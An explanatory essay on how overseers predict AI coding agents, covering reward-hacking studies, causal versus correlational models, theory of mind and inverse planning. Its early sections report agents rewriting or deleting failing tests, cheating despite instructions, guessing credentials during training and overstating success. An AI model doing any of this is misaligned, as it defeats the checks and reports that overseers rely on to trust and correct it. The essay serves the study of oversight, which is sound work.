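# How humans predict and understand the behaviour of complex artificial agents

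## What it means to predict an agent and to understand it

People often predict what others will do. A driver judges whether the car ahead will stop, and a bank judges whether a company will repay its loan. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its situation, and it can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Psychologists have long studied how people make these judgements about agents with little time and information. The subject now has practical importance because companies give real work to AI systems, and someone has to decide in advance what such a system may do on its own, often in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

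### A coding agent and its overseer

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands. Programmers check their work with tests, short pieces of code that run the program on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. Suppose four tests fail and a programmer tells the agent to get them passing. The agent can find and repair the fault in the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. An overseer, meaning a person or institution that must judge an AI system's conduct and can approve, correct or stop it, has to predict before the run which the agent will do. The overseer uses this prediction to decide whether to let the agent edit the test files and whether anybody should read its changes line by line afterwards.

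For the research lab Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that kept failing, then reported the tests as converted.

An edited test is not a bad sign in itself, though. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how coding agents repair slow programs, found that 37% of 1,259 repairs changed at least one test file, mostly by adding new test cases. Only 3 of the 472 repairs that touched tests removed any. The overseer therefore needs to predict whether the agent will make the tests pass while leaving the program wrong, not whether it will edit the tests. Researchers call it cheating, or reward hacking, when an agent gets the score without doing the work that the score stands for.

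### Why nobody can look the answer up in the code

Reading the code of one of today's coding agents won't show what it does about failing tests, because the behaviour of the language model inside it comes from training. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, the developer shapes the result into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. After that the weights usually stay fixed, but the prompt (the instructions, files and earlier messages that the model receives) varies. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer can often learn something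 from this text, but it is also an output of the network and may not be a full record of what produced the action.

The developers wrote the training procedure but did not directly write the model's behaviour, so no line of code specifies what to do about a failing test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the resulting behaviour can surprise developers. Some training tasks gave the model a login screen but no password. Guessing common passwords worked, so training encouraged it. Staff found this by reading transcripts while training was under way. They had checked the tasks beforehand, but with older and weaker models that did not find some of the tricks. They then built new tasks without the flaw, and every Claude model they tried guessed at credentials every time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) makes the general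 point that how models come to behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

### Four abilities that pass for one

That leaves prediction from the outside. The word covers at least four abilities, and an overseer may have one and lack the next.

The most modest kind of prediction is predicting an agent's next action in a familiar situation. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the written task descriptions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected value had been changed. Somebody who had watched a few dozen of those runs could predict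 that GPT-5 would cheat on the next one and be right about three times in four, without knowing why it cheats.

Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is harder. Zhong and colleagues made the same kind of change to tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained programming puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of them. The observer who expected it to cheat because it had cheated on the repair jobs would almost always be wrong.

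Two newer results show the same pattern. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, had AI agents work on programming problems in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that saw only honest work. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, cites those figures and describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in an ordinary software project. Mawer planted an old cheat in the code, with a note that a reviewer had approved it, and ran a coding agent 200 times, but the agent never copied the cheat. The two studies used different models and different forms of precedent, and either difference might explain the gap.

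How well predictions hold in new settings also depends on the agent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the observer was a statistical procedure that inferred a model's hidden estimate of how likely something was and used it to predict the model's choices. This worked well for highly capable models. For less capable models, whose behaviour was less consistent across settings, the predictions got markedly worse when the procedure had no examples from the setting in question.

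An overseer may also need to predict the effect of a change, such as rewording the agent's instructions. In one set of tasks from Zhong and colleagues' *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. Firmer instructions produced no such drop on a task described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 set out to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended (figures reprinted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Each prompt had 20 runs, so the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs and may be noise. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because it told the model what to do instead, which was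 to stop and point out the faulty test, but this is a guess because the tasks also differed.

Vaid's experiments show how someone can predict agents' behaviour well and still be wrong about the effect of a change. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, and agents in teams cheated in 33% of cases in the first round, before they had seen anything from their teammates. "Teams cheat more" would have been a good forecasting rule, on new problems as well as old ones, and an overseer who acted on it would have split up the teams. But a further experiment by Vaid traced the cheating to a single sentence that only the teams had been given, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated, so splitting up the teams without removing the sentence would not have helped.

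Explaining an action already taken is also a separate task. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models the option to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. An overseer can use that result without knowing why the effect differed. Similarly, METR could not say for certain why o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks but in every run of one task from another collection. METR suggests that the model could see the whole scoring program in the second collection, that those tasks were harder, or that the software around the model may have made the difference. Each explanation would lead an overseer to change something different.

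People can also explain an agent's behaviour without having predicted it. Rogero recounts how versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI later traced the habit to a training signal for a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score texts with such creatures higher. The explanation is convincing, but it came after several models had picked up the habit. People who explain past behaviour already know what happened, so a good explanation is weak evidence that they could have predicted it.

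### Correlational models, causal models and heuristics

An overseer can make such predictions with a correlational model or a causal one. A correlational model records which things tend to occur together, such as "agents in teams cheat more", and predicts one from observing another. A causal model represents what produces what, such as "the sentence about acceptance raises cheating, and teams happen to get that sentence". Both models give the same forecast as long as teams and the sentence occur together, but their forecasts differ when somebody changes one and leaves the other alone. This difference between observing and intervening has an exact mathematical form.

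An overseer who has already tried the strict prompt on these tasks can look up the result in the record and needs no causal model. A causal model is useful for predicting the effects of changes that nobody has tried. It can describe beliefs and desires instead of weights and circuits, as in "it thinks the test is wrong and wants to finish the job". The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this approach the intentional stance.

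A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. Examples are "it cheated last time, so it will cheat again" and "the more capable model cheats more". Heuristics can rest on correlations or on causal beliefs, and some predict very well for the little effort they take. Others are accurate only in some settings. Rogero cites three comparisons of whether more capable models cheat more. One found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models; *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, except among Claude models; and a third found that more capable models cheat less.

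### How to score a prediction

Suppose the coding agent cheats in 5 of every 100 runs. Its base rate of cheating, the share of runs in which it cheats, is then 5%. An overseer who always answers "no", perhaps without reading anything, is 95% accurate but catches none of the cheating. A second overseer marks ten runs as suspect and catches four of the five cheats. With six false alarms and one miss, the second overseer is only 93% accurate, despite catching most of the cheating. An accuracy figure therefore means little until it is compared with the accuracy that someone could achieve by knowing only the base rate.

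Forecasts can also be probabilities, which can be checked for calibration. An overseer is well calibrated if about 40% of the runs given a forecast of 40% turn out to involve cheating, and likewise for every other figure. Calibration is not enough either, because someone who says "5%" before every run is perfectly calibrated here but gives no help in choosing which runs to read. The overseer with the ten suspects could say 40% for those and about 1% for the other ninety, which is just as well calibrated and far more useful. A common measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate runs with cheating from runs without it. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a cheat, 0 for none), so lower is better. A constant "no" scores 0.050, a constant 5% scores 0.0475, and the forecast with ten suspects scores about 0.034.

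The base rate depends on how the behaviour is defined and where it is measured. Anthropic's automated graders flagged attempts at cheating in roughly 20% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes on one set of tasks, while on a large family of coding tasks cheating earned a reward in about 0.06%. Zhang found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. A forecaster who always predicts "no" will therefore have excellent accuracy on some of these measures but mediocre accuracy on others.

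Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied this kind of scoring at OpenAI. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misconduct. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures and compared them with a baseline that assumed each kind would be exactly as frequent as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer than the baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose true rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer on 8. The baseline was therefore hard to beat when rates were stable, which is also when an overseer least needs a forecast. The simulation's largest error was on a form of reward hacking, which it predicted would occur 1.7 times per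 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Behaviour that rare can be missed in testing and still occur often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. If a model does something once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries will miss it 99 times in 100, but a billion queries will produce it about 10,000 times.

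### Correlation or cause

People may predict an agent from correlations they have seen in its behaviour or from a causal model of its mind. The difference hardly matters for a coding agent that does the same job in the same project every day, but much of an overseer's work consists of making changes, such as granting access to the test files, rewriting an instruction, or approving a new version of the model. Overseers who rely on correlations may have an accurate record of last month's runs and still have no guidance about the effects of these changes. They would need to see the agent under many different conditions, including some that someone has altered on purpose. Overseers who rely on a causal model can make a prediction for every new case, but they may have based the model on humans and expect, for example, that an agent caught rewriting a test will be more careful next time. More examples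 of ordinary runs would do little to correct this, because a wrong causal model can fit ordinary runs perfectly well.

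## Correlational and causal models of another mind

A correlational model and a causal model can fit the same records and still disagree about what an overseer should do. Take an invented coding agent that works on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It comments its code, which means adding notes for human readers, in 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. It tampers with the tests in 2% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Among tasks of the same difficulty, tampering is equally common with and without comments. The expected counts are:

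| Tasks | Commented runs | Tampering in these | Uncommented runs | Tampering in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 1.6 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 20 | 6.0 | 80 | 24.0 |
| All | 100 | 7.6 | 100 | 24.4 |

An overseer who records comments and tampering but not task difficulty finds tampering in 7.6% of commented runs and 24.4% of uncommented ones. Despite this correlation, ordering the agent to comment every run would leave the overall tampering rate at 16%, because difficulty leads this agent to tamper and half the tasks would still be hard.

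### Observing a feature and setting it

Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases where X is observed to equal x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside. In the example, P(tampering | comments) is 0.076 and P(tampering | do(comments)) is 0.16.

The two numbers differ because a comment the agent chose to write is evidence about the task. Of the 100 runs with comments, 80 were on easy tasks, so an overseer who sees comments should raise the probability of an easy task from 50% to 80% and expect less tampering. When the agent is ordered to write comments, they appear on every task, so they don't help the overseer tell whether a task is easy.

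To calculate the 16%, the overseer needs a causal model. Here it is a diagram with one arrow from difficulty to commenting and another from difficulty to tampering. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the general rule. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For this agent the product is P(difficulty) × P(commenting | difficulty) × P(tampering | difficulty). Setting a variable removes its own factor and leaves the others alone, so an order to comment removes the middle factor:

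P(tampering | do(comments)) = P(easy) × P(tampering | easy) + P(hard) × P(tampering | hard) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16

The rule assumes a clean intervention, which *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) describes as one that fixes the feature regardless of its usual causes and does not affect the outcome by any other route. Real instructions to an AI system can easily fail this test. For example, an agent might take an order to comment its code as a sign that somebody will read the work, and tamper less for that reason rather than because of the comments.

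The overseer could not have derived the 16% from the record of comments and tampering alone. If writing comments made the agent more careful and difficulty played no part, the record would contain the same tampering rates, 7.6% with comments and 24.4% without, but ordering comments would cut tampering to 7.6%. More generally, observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

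*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes the hierarchy's three levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining concerns cases that have already happened. An overseer who finds tampering in a commented run might ask whether the agent would have left the tests alone if it had not commented. The task was probably hard, because 6 of the 7.6 expected cases of this kind (79%) come from hard tasks. Imagining the run without comments does not make the task any easier, and in this model the agent would have tampered anyway. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the same reasoning with a small barn fire that a sprinkler puts out. To ask what would have happened if the sprinkler had failed, one has to keep the fire in the story, even though an idle sprinkler would normally suggest that there was no fire.

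### Harold, Grace and the food truck

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) applies the distinction to minds. In its example, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it this morning in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace, who knows all this, can predict that he will walk north.

Psychologists have long used false-belief tasks like this one to study theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict an agent's actions by the beliefs, desires and perceptions that cause them. Grace may reason that Harold saw the truck in the north lot, therefore believes it is there, and wants Lebanese food. But she could make the same prediction from a rule she learned by watching him: when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. A purely correlational model can therefore pass a false-belief task.

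A correlational model is less useful if Grace wants Harold to find the truck. Suppose he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door is then an excellent predictor of where he will go. But urging him to use the south door would not help, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot and would turn north once outside. With a causal model, Grace can see that she needs to change his belief, which she can do by telling him to look out of the south window, where he will see the truck.

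A good plan can also link two things that have hardly been correlated in the past. In an example from Ho and colleagues, Grace tries to send Harold south without revealing the truck's location to Luke, who shares their office. She announces that there are free t-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke does not. Talk of t-shirts does not normally lead people to Lebanese food, so Grace would be unlikely to get this idea from a record of past lunches.

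People can also influence each other by habit, without a model of the other person. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smiles, she may come to use it more often around him. People acting from habit repeat actions that were rewarded before, without predicting their effects, and may continue even after they stop wanting the reward. A programmer who ends every prompt with "take your time" because earlier runs with those words went well may also be acting from habit.

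Ho and colleagues call correlational prediction and habit "siloed", since correlations cannot select actions and habits cannot predict events. Theory of mind can do both, but it takes more effort. A predictor can stop once the likely outcome is clear, while a planner has to think of possible actions, simulate their effects and compare them, and there is almost no limit to what Grace could say to Harold. Ho and colleagues hypothesise that people use all three, relying on correlations and habits for much of everyday life and on theory of mind when the situation or the goal is new. This is not an experimental result, and what people rely on when time is short is a separate empirical question. Ho and colleagues also leave open how an experimenter could tell whether a correct prediction came from theory of mind or from a well-trained correlational model.

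### Why new interventions call for a causal model

The argument for causal models, as it applies to an overseer, has four premises:

1. A correlational model predicts from relations that held in the cases somebody observed.
2. Setting a feature cuts it off from its usual causes. Some of the old relations then disappear and others survive.
3. Observational records alone almost never determine which relations will survive.
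4. A causal model does determine this, because it specifies what each variable depends on.

An overseer who must predict the effect of an untried change therefore needs a causal model, or something that contains the same information.

The case for causal models is weaker in novel situations, because a new situation may leave the old relations intact. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty north lot, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there. A causal model helps because Grace can reuse its parts, combining what she knows about Harold's desires with a belief he has never had before. Ho and colleagues say only that such problems are the most likely to benefit from a causal model. A correlation may also hold in a new setting, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will. For example, GPT-5's cheating on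 repair jobs did not carry over to short puzzles.

### Correlations that come from experiments

An overseer can run experiments instead of relying on observational records. Suppose the overseer of the invented agent flips a coin before each run to decide whether to require comments. Hard tasks then make up about half of both groups, the tampering rate is about 16% in each, and the correlation correctly measures the effect of requiring comments. Someone with a large enough collection of such trials could predict the effects of many interventions without drawing a causal diagram. Developers can collect these trials more easily than psychologists can, because they can run an AI system on the same task thousands of times, which is impossible with a person.

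Breaking the original records down by difficulty would also work, because tampering is equally common with and without comments within each difficulty level. But the overseer has to know to hold difficulty constant, and cannot learn this from the records. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions that a purely associational analysis does not.

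*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a learner can acquire a strategy for discovering and using causal links from records alone, although Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks as beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. The learner faced a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. In training it took no actions of its own. It learned to imitate an expert that first set each variable in turn to discover the links, and then set whichever one would best raise a target variable. D never influenced E in training. In the hardest test D was the best variable to set to raise E, and the learner, now able to act, still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy much better than they matched strategies based on correlations.

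This result only partly supports the objection. The learner had studied records of interventions, but it still had to intervene during the test because observing was not enough. An overseer might likewise learn how to investigate AI systems by reading other people's experiments, but would still have to run new experiments on a new model.

Richens and Everitt prove that if a decision-maker's regret (the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible one) stays small under a large set of interventions on its environment, its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero. This holds whatever the system's design and training, apart from some finely tuned exceptions.

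The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. For example, an overseer might read the agent's changes whenever the risk of tampering exceeds 10%, knowing what share of the tasks is hard but not which ones. For the invented agent, the overseer should start reading when hard tasks exceed about 29% of the mix. An onlooker who knows the 10% threshold and sees the overseer start reading at that point learns one equation relating the tampering rates on easy and hard tasks. The points at which the decision changes under other mixtures of interventions give more equations, and enough of them determine the whole model.

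A correlational model that predicted every intervention correctly would therefore contain a causal model, even if nobody had built one in. The objection does not refute the premises, but they show only that an overseer needs the causal information in some form, not necessarily as an explicit theory of the agent. The theorem also requires competence under interventions on all the relevant variables, so a forecaster who handles only a few of them may have only part of the causal model. The proofs assume that the decision does not affect the environment, which is true of forecasting but not of choosing an instruction for the agent. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

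### When a causal model predicts worse

The causal model discussed so far has been correct. Overseers rarely have a correct model, and even accurate causal knowledge can lead to poor forecasts if it makes them ignore other cues.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal and non-causal predictors on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. For each task, they chose the features that most clearly influence the outcome, trained one set of machine learning models on those features and another on all available features, and tested both in a new domain, such as a different group of people. The models with all features were more accurate on every task, in both the original and new domains. For diabetes, only 4 of the 25 features counted as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. High blood pressure was excluded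 because diabetes tends to cause it, but it still helps predict who has diabetes. Adding features that the outcome causes generally improved accuracy in new domains.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of those datasets and found that many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income data, had unstable relations to the outcome. Either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured common causes. Many non-causal features, by contrast, barely changed between domains. The researchers then simulated an outcome that depended on one causal feature and was correlated with several others. The model with all features predicted best when the other correlations stayed the same in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature predicted best when those correlations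 reversed. They add that a small shift may not remove the advantage of the non-causal features.

A predictor that uses only relations certain to hold under new conditions can also be too cautious. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a new population, where leaving out a symptom makes the predictions worse if the symptom is informative and happens not to shift.

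Comments are a cue of this sort for the invented coding agent. An overseer who cannot see how hard a task is and forecasts a 16% chance of tampering for every run gets a Brier score of 0.134. Using the comments improves the score to 0.127, and knowing the difficulty would improve it to 0.115. An overseer who firmly but wrongly believed that long sessions cause tampering might ignore the comments and do worse than someone with no theory. Any stable cue is therefore worth using to decide which runs to read, even a pattern inside the network that is only correlated with tampering.

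Comments stop being a useful cue once the overseer orders them everywhere. The correlational forecast becomes 7.6% for every run, which predicts about 15 cases in 200 runs when 32 will occur. Its Brier score is then 0.141, worse than the score for a constant forecast of 16%. A causal belief that comments make the agent careful would produce the same bad forecast, so a causal model doesn't prevent this error if it gets the direction of causation wrong.

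### What people do with causal models

Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people distinguish observing a feature from setting it. In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, the same structure as difficulty causing both comments and tampering. The other half learned that sonin causes pixin, which in turn causes xanthan. Everyone then studied the same 20 cases, in which nobody had intervened, and answered questions about 20 new animals.

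| Causal structure | Question | Mean answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | Sonin observed to be high | 14.8 | 16 |
| Pixin causes both | Sonin raised by a doctor | 9.0 | 10 |
| Chain from sonin to xanthan | Sonin observed to be high | 13.7 | 16 |
| Chain from sonin to xanthan | Sonin raised by a doctor | 14.0 | 16 |

Each answer is the number of animals, out of 20, that should have high xanthan. Students who relied only on the correlation in the data would have given the same answer to both questions under either structure. On average, the actual students gave different answers only where the causal structure required it, although they had seen no interventions. Asking about the same feature both when it is observed and when it is set by intervention also partly solves Ho and colleagues' problem of telling which kind of model somebody is using.

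The students were less accurate when the doctor lowered sonin. The common-cause group expected an average of 6.3 animals with high xanthan, when the right answer was again 10. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 for the question about raised sonin, so most students may not have been close to the right answer even when the mean was. The experimenters had also given the students the causal diagram. Nobody can give an overseer a complete diagram of a new AI system, and finding the structure is harder than using it. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) gave people data from a causal chain and asked them to pick the model that had produced it. Those who could intervene chose correctly more often than those who could only observe.

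People also use causal models to judge past events. Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021) describes experiments by the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues with simulated billiard balls. In one, a brick blocks ball B's path to a gate, but ball A knocks B around the brick and through the gate. People say A caused B to go through. If the balls move in exactly the same way but there is no brick, most people say A did not cause it, because B would have gone through anyway. Eye-tracking supports the idea that people simulate what would have happened without the collision, because while watching they also look along the path B would have taken.

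*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) extended this work from balls to agents. In its first experiment, a player on a small grid had 10 steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path, with doors that opened and closed at random. Three groups of 50 people watched 18 trials. Before each trial, one group judged whether the player would win on the path it was about to take. The second group saw the whole trial and judged whether the player would have won on the other path. The third judged whether the player had won or lost because of the path it took.

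Across the trials, these causal judgements correlated at 0.96 with the judgements about what would have happened on the other path, but at only 0.21 with the judgements made beforehand. People seem to have compared the outcome with an alternative that took account of when the doors had opened. However, a heuristic model that used only the outcome and the doors' final positions also did well, with a correlation of 0.90. Its average error was smaller, at 12.3 points on a 100-point scale against 15.7, though it had more adjustable parameters. Wu and colleagues favour the simulation account because the heuristic could not distinguish trials in which a door opened early from those in which it opened late. The result is good evidence that people can simulate an agent's alternatives, but the world they were tested on was tiny and they knew its rules. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive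 Science, how mental simulation could scale up to something as complicated as an economy is an unsolved problem.

The second experiment, with another 150 people and 24 trials, added a blue player who could push or pull boxes to help or hinder a red one. Judgements of whether red had succeeded or failed because of blue correlated at 0.84 with judgements of what would have happened without blue. Adding people's judgements of blue's intentions raised the correlation to 0.96 and cut the average error from 25.6 points to 9.5. Wu and colleagues' model of those intentions infers goals from actions, a method related to inverse planning. In one trial, blue pushed a box into red's way when another box was already blocking the star. Red would have failed anyway, but people still gave blue a good deal of the responsibility.

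That is not necessarily a mistake, since a simple counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. It could still mislead an overseer who has to decide what to change after a failed run. If the agent's actions look hostile, the overseer may attribute the failure to the agent and overlook a fault in the program that would have caused the same failure even without the agent's actions.

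## Predicting by beliefs and desires

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares predicting an agent by its beliefs and desires with two other methods, using the example of a player trying to anticipate a chess computer's next move.

### Three stances

The player could predict the chess computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This stance works in principle for anything, and it is the only one that can predict a breakdown, such as what flood water will do to the circuits. But a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to predict a chess move this way, so people mostly use the physical stance for simple faults, such as when the machine does nothing because it isn't plugged in.

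A player who has the program can instead follow its instructions and work out its reply to any move. This is called taking the design stance. The player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that every part works as designed, which makes prediction much easier. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails when the clock stops working as designed, for example when it is pumped full of liquid helium, an example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981).

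A player taking the intentional stance works out the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. The player doesn't need to know any physics or programming, but must assume that the machine is well designed as well as working properly, so the prediction fails wherever the machine has a weakness. It can also fail if the player is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the player isn't good enough at chess to find the best one. Dennett still thought this was the only workable stance towards the best chess computers of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to follow. He treats the choice of stance as a practical one. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and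 the physical stance when repairing it.

*True Believers* describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor decides to treat the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them. By default, the predictor assumes the system believes every relevant truth it has had the chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trick or a lie. The resulting predictions are often imprecise. In a typical chess position, they narrow a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones.

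Predictions from beliefs and desires also take very little effort for how much they predict. In one of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home within the hour. The observer predicts that a car will stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics could predict the same thing, but only by calculating the path of every vehicle that might have hit the car on the way.

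The two alternatives to the intentional stance work poorly for a language model. A computer can run the network's arithmetic in full, but this gives the output for one input and no rule for predicting the next. The design stance gives only rough predictions, because the developers designed the training and not the behaviour. An overseer who knows that training rewarded passing tests may expect some cheating but be unable to say when it will happen. That leaves the intentional stance, but its successful predictions reveal little about the mechanism. Dennett predicts that more than 900 out of 1,000 American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but it would hold for anybody competent at arithmetic and doesn't show how a brain multiplies. Similarly, an overseer who correctly predicts a coding agent's behaviour from its goals has learned little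 about how it will go wrong.

### Working back from an action to an aim

An overseer usually sees actions and has to infer the aim behind them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made this into a calculation. It starts with a rule for how an agent with a given goal chooses among its possible actions:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all possible actions

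The utility of an action is what the agent gains by it, given the goal, minus what the action costs. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best action. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to go from action to goal:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal beforehand, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

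An action tells an observer more about what an agent wants when it takes more time or effort. A person who crosses town for a coffee probably wants it more than a person who takes one from the next table. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this reasoning the naive utility calculus. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), by the age of five children attribute beliefs and desires on the assumption that agents seek the greatest reward for the least cost. Similarly, if a coding agent spends an hour repairing a program when it could have deleted the failing test in a second, that is good evidence that it wants a working program.

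Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that a coding agent aims only at passing the tests. If it does, the overseer expects it to rewrite a failing test in 40% of runs. If it doesn't, the figure is 2%. The overseer then sees the agent rewrite a test:

P(aims only at passing | edit) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.04 / 0.058 ≈ 0.69

One edit raises the probability of the hypothesis from a low value to 0.69, because an edit is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The overseer's forecast of an edit in the next run rises from 5.8% to about 28%. A second edit would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.98, while a run without an edit would lower it only to 0.58.

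These results depend heavily on how often a well-behaved agent does the same thing. In the study of slow programs described earlier, 37% of repairs changed a test file, mostly by adding new cases. If the overseer counted every change to a test file as an edit, and so used 37% instead of 2% but kept the 40%, the probability would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11.

They also depend on β. Suppose the agent can only edit the test or repair the program, and the utilities are still those that produced the 40% and the 2%. Doubling β changes those figures to 31% and 0.04%, and the edit then raises the probability of a bad aim to 0.99. Halving β changes them to 45% and 12.5%, and the edit raises the probability only to 0.29. The same edit is close to proof of a bad aim in a very consistent agent but fairly weak evidence in an erratic one. So the overseer needs some idea of how consistently the agent pursues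 its aims, as well as a list of possible aims.

### Food trucks again

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to beliefs and compared it with human judgements. Sixteen people watched animations of a hungry student on a small campus with two parking spots that could hold Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food trucks. In one animation, the student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

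The participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The researchers compared these ratings with their full model, two versions of it that each lacked a part, and a rule based on movement alone, such as "he wants it because he walked towards it". The table shows how well each correlated with the average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
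| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Versions of the model that left out false beliefs or the effort of walking could not account for the belief ratings at all. If walking takes no effort, an observer cannot infer from a detour what the student hoped to find. The model based on movement cues, which had ten weights fitted to the data, predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model but was the worst at predicting the desire ratings. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred from somebody's path where three hidden food carts stood. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-cue model.

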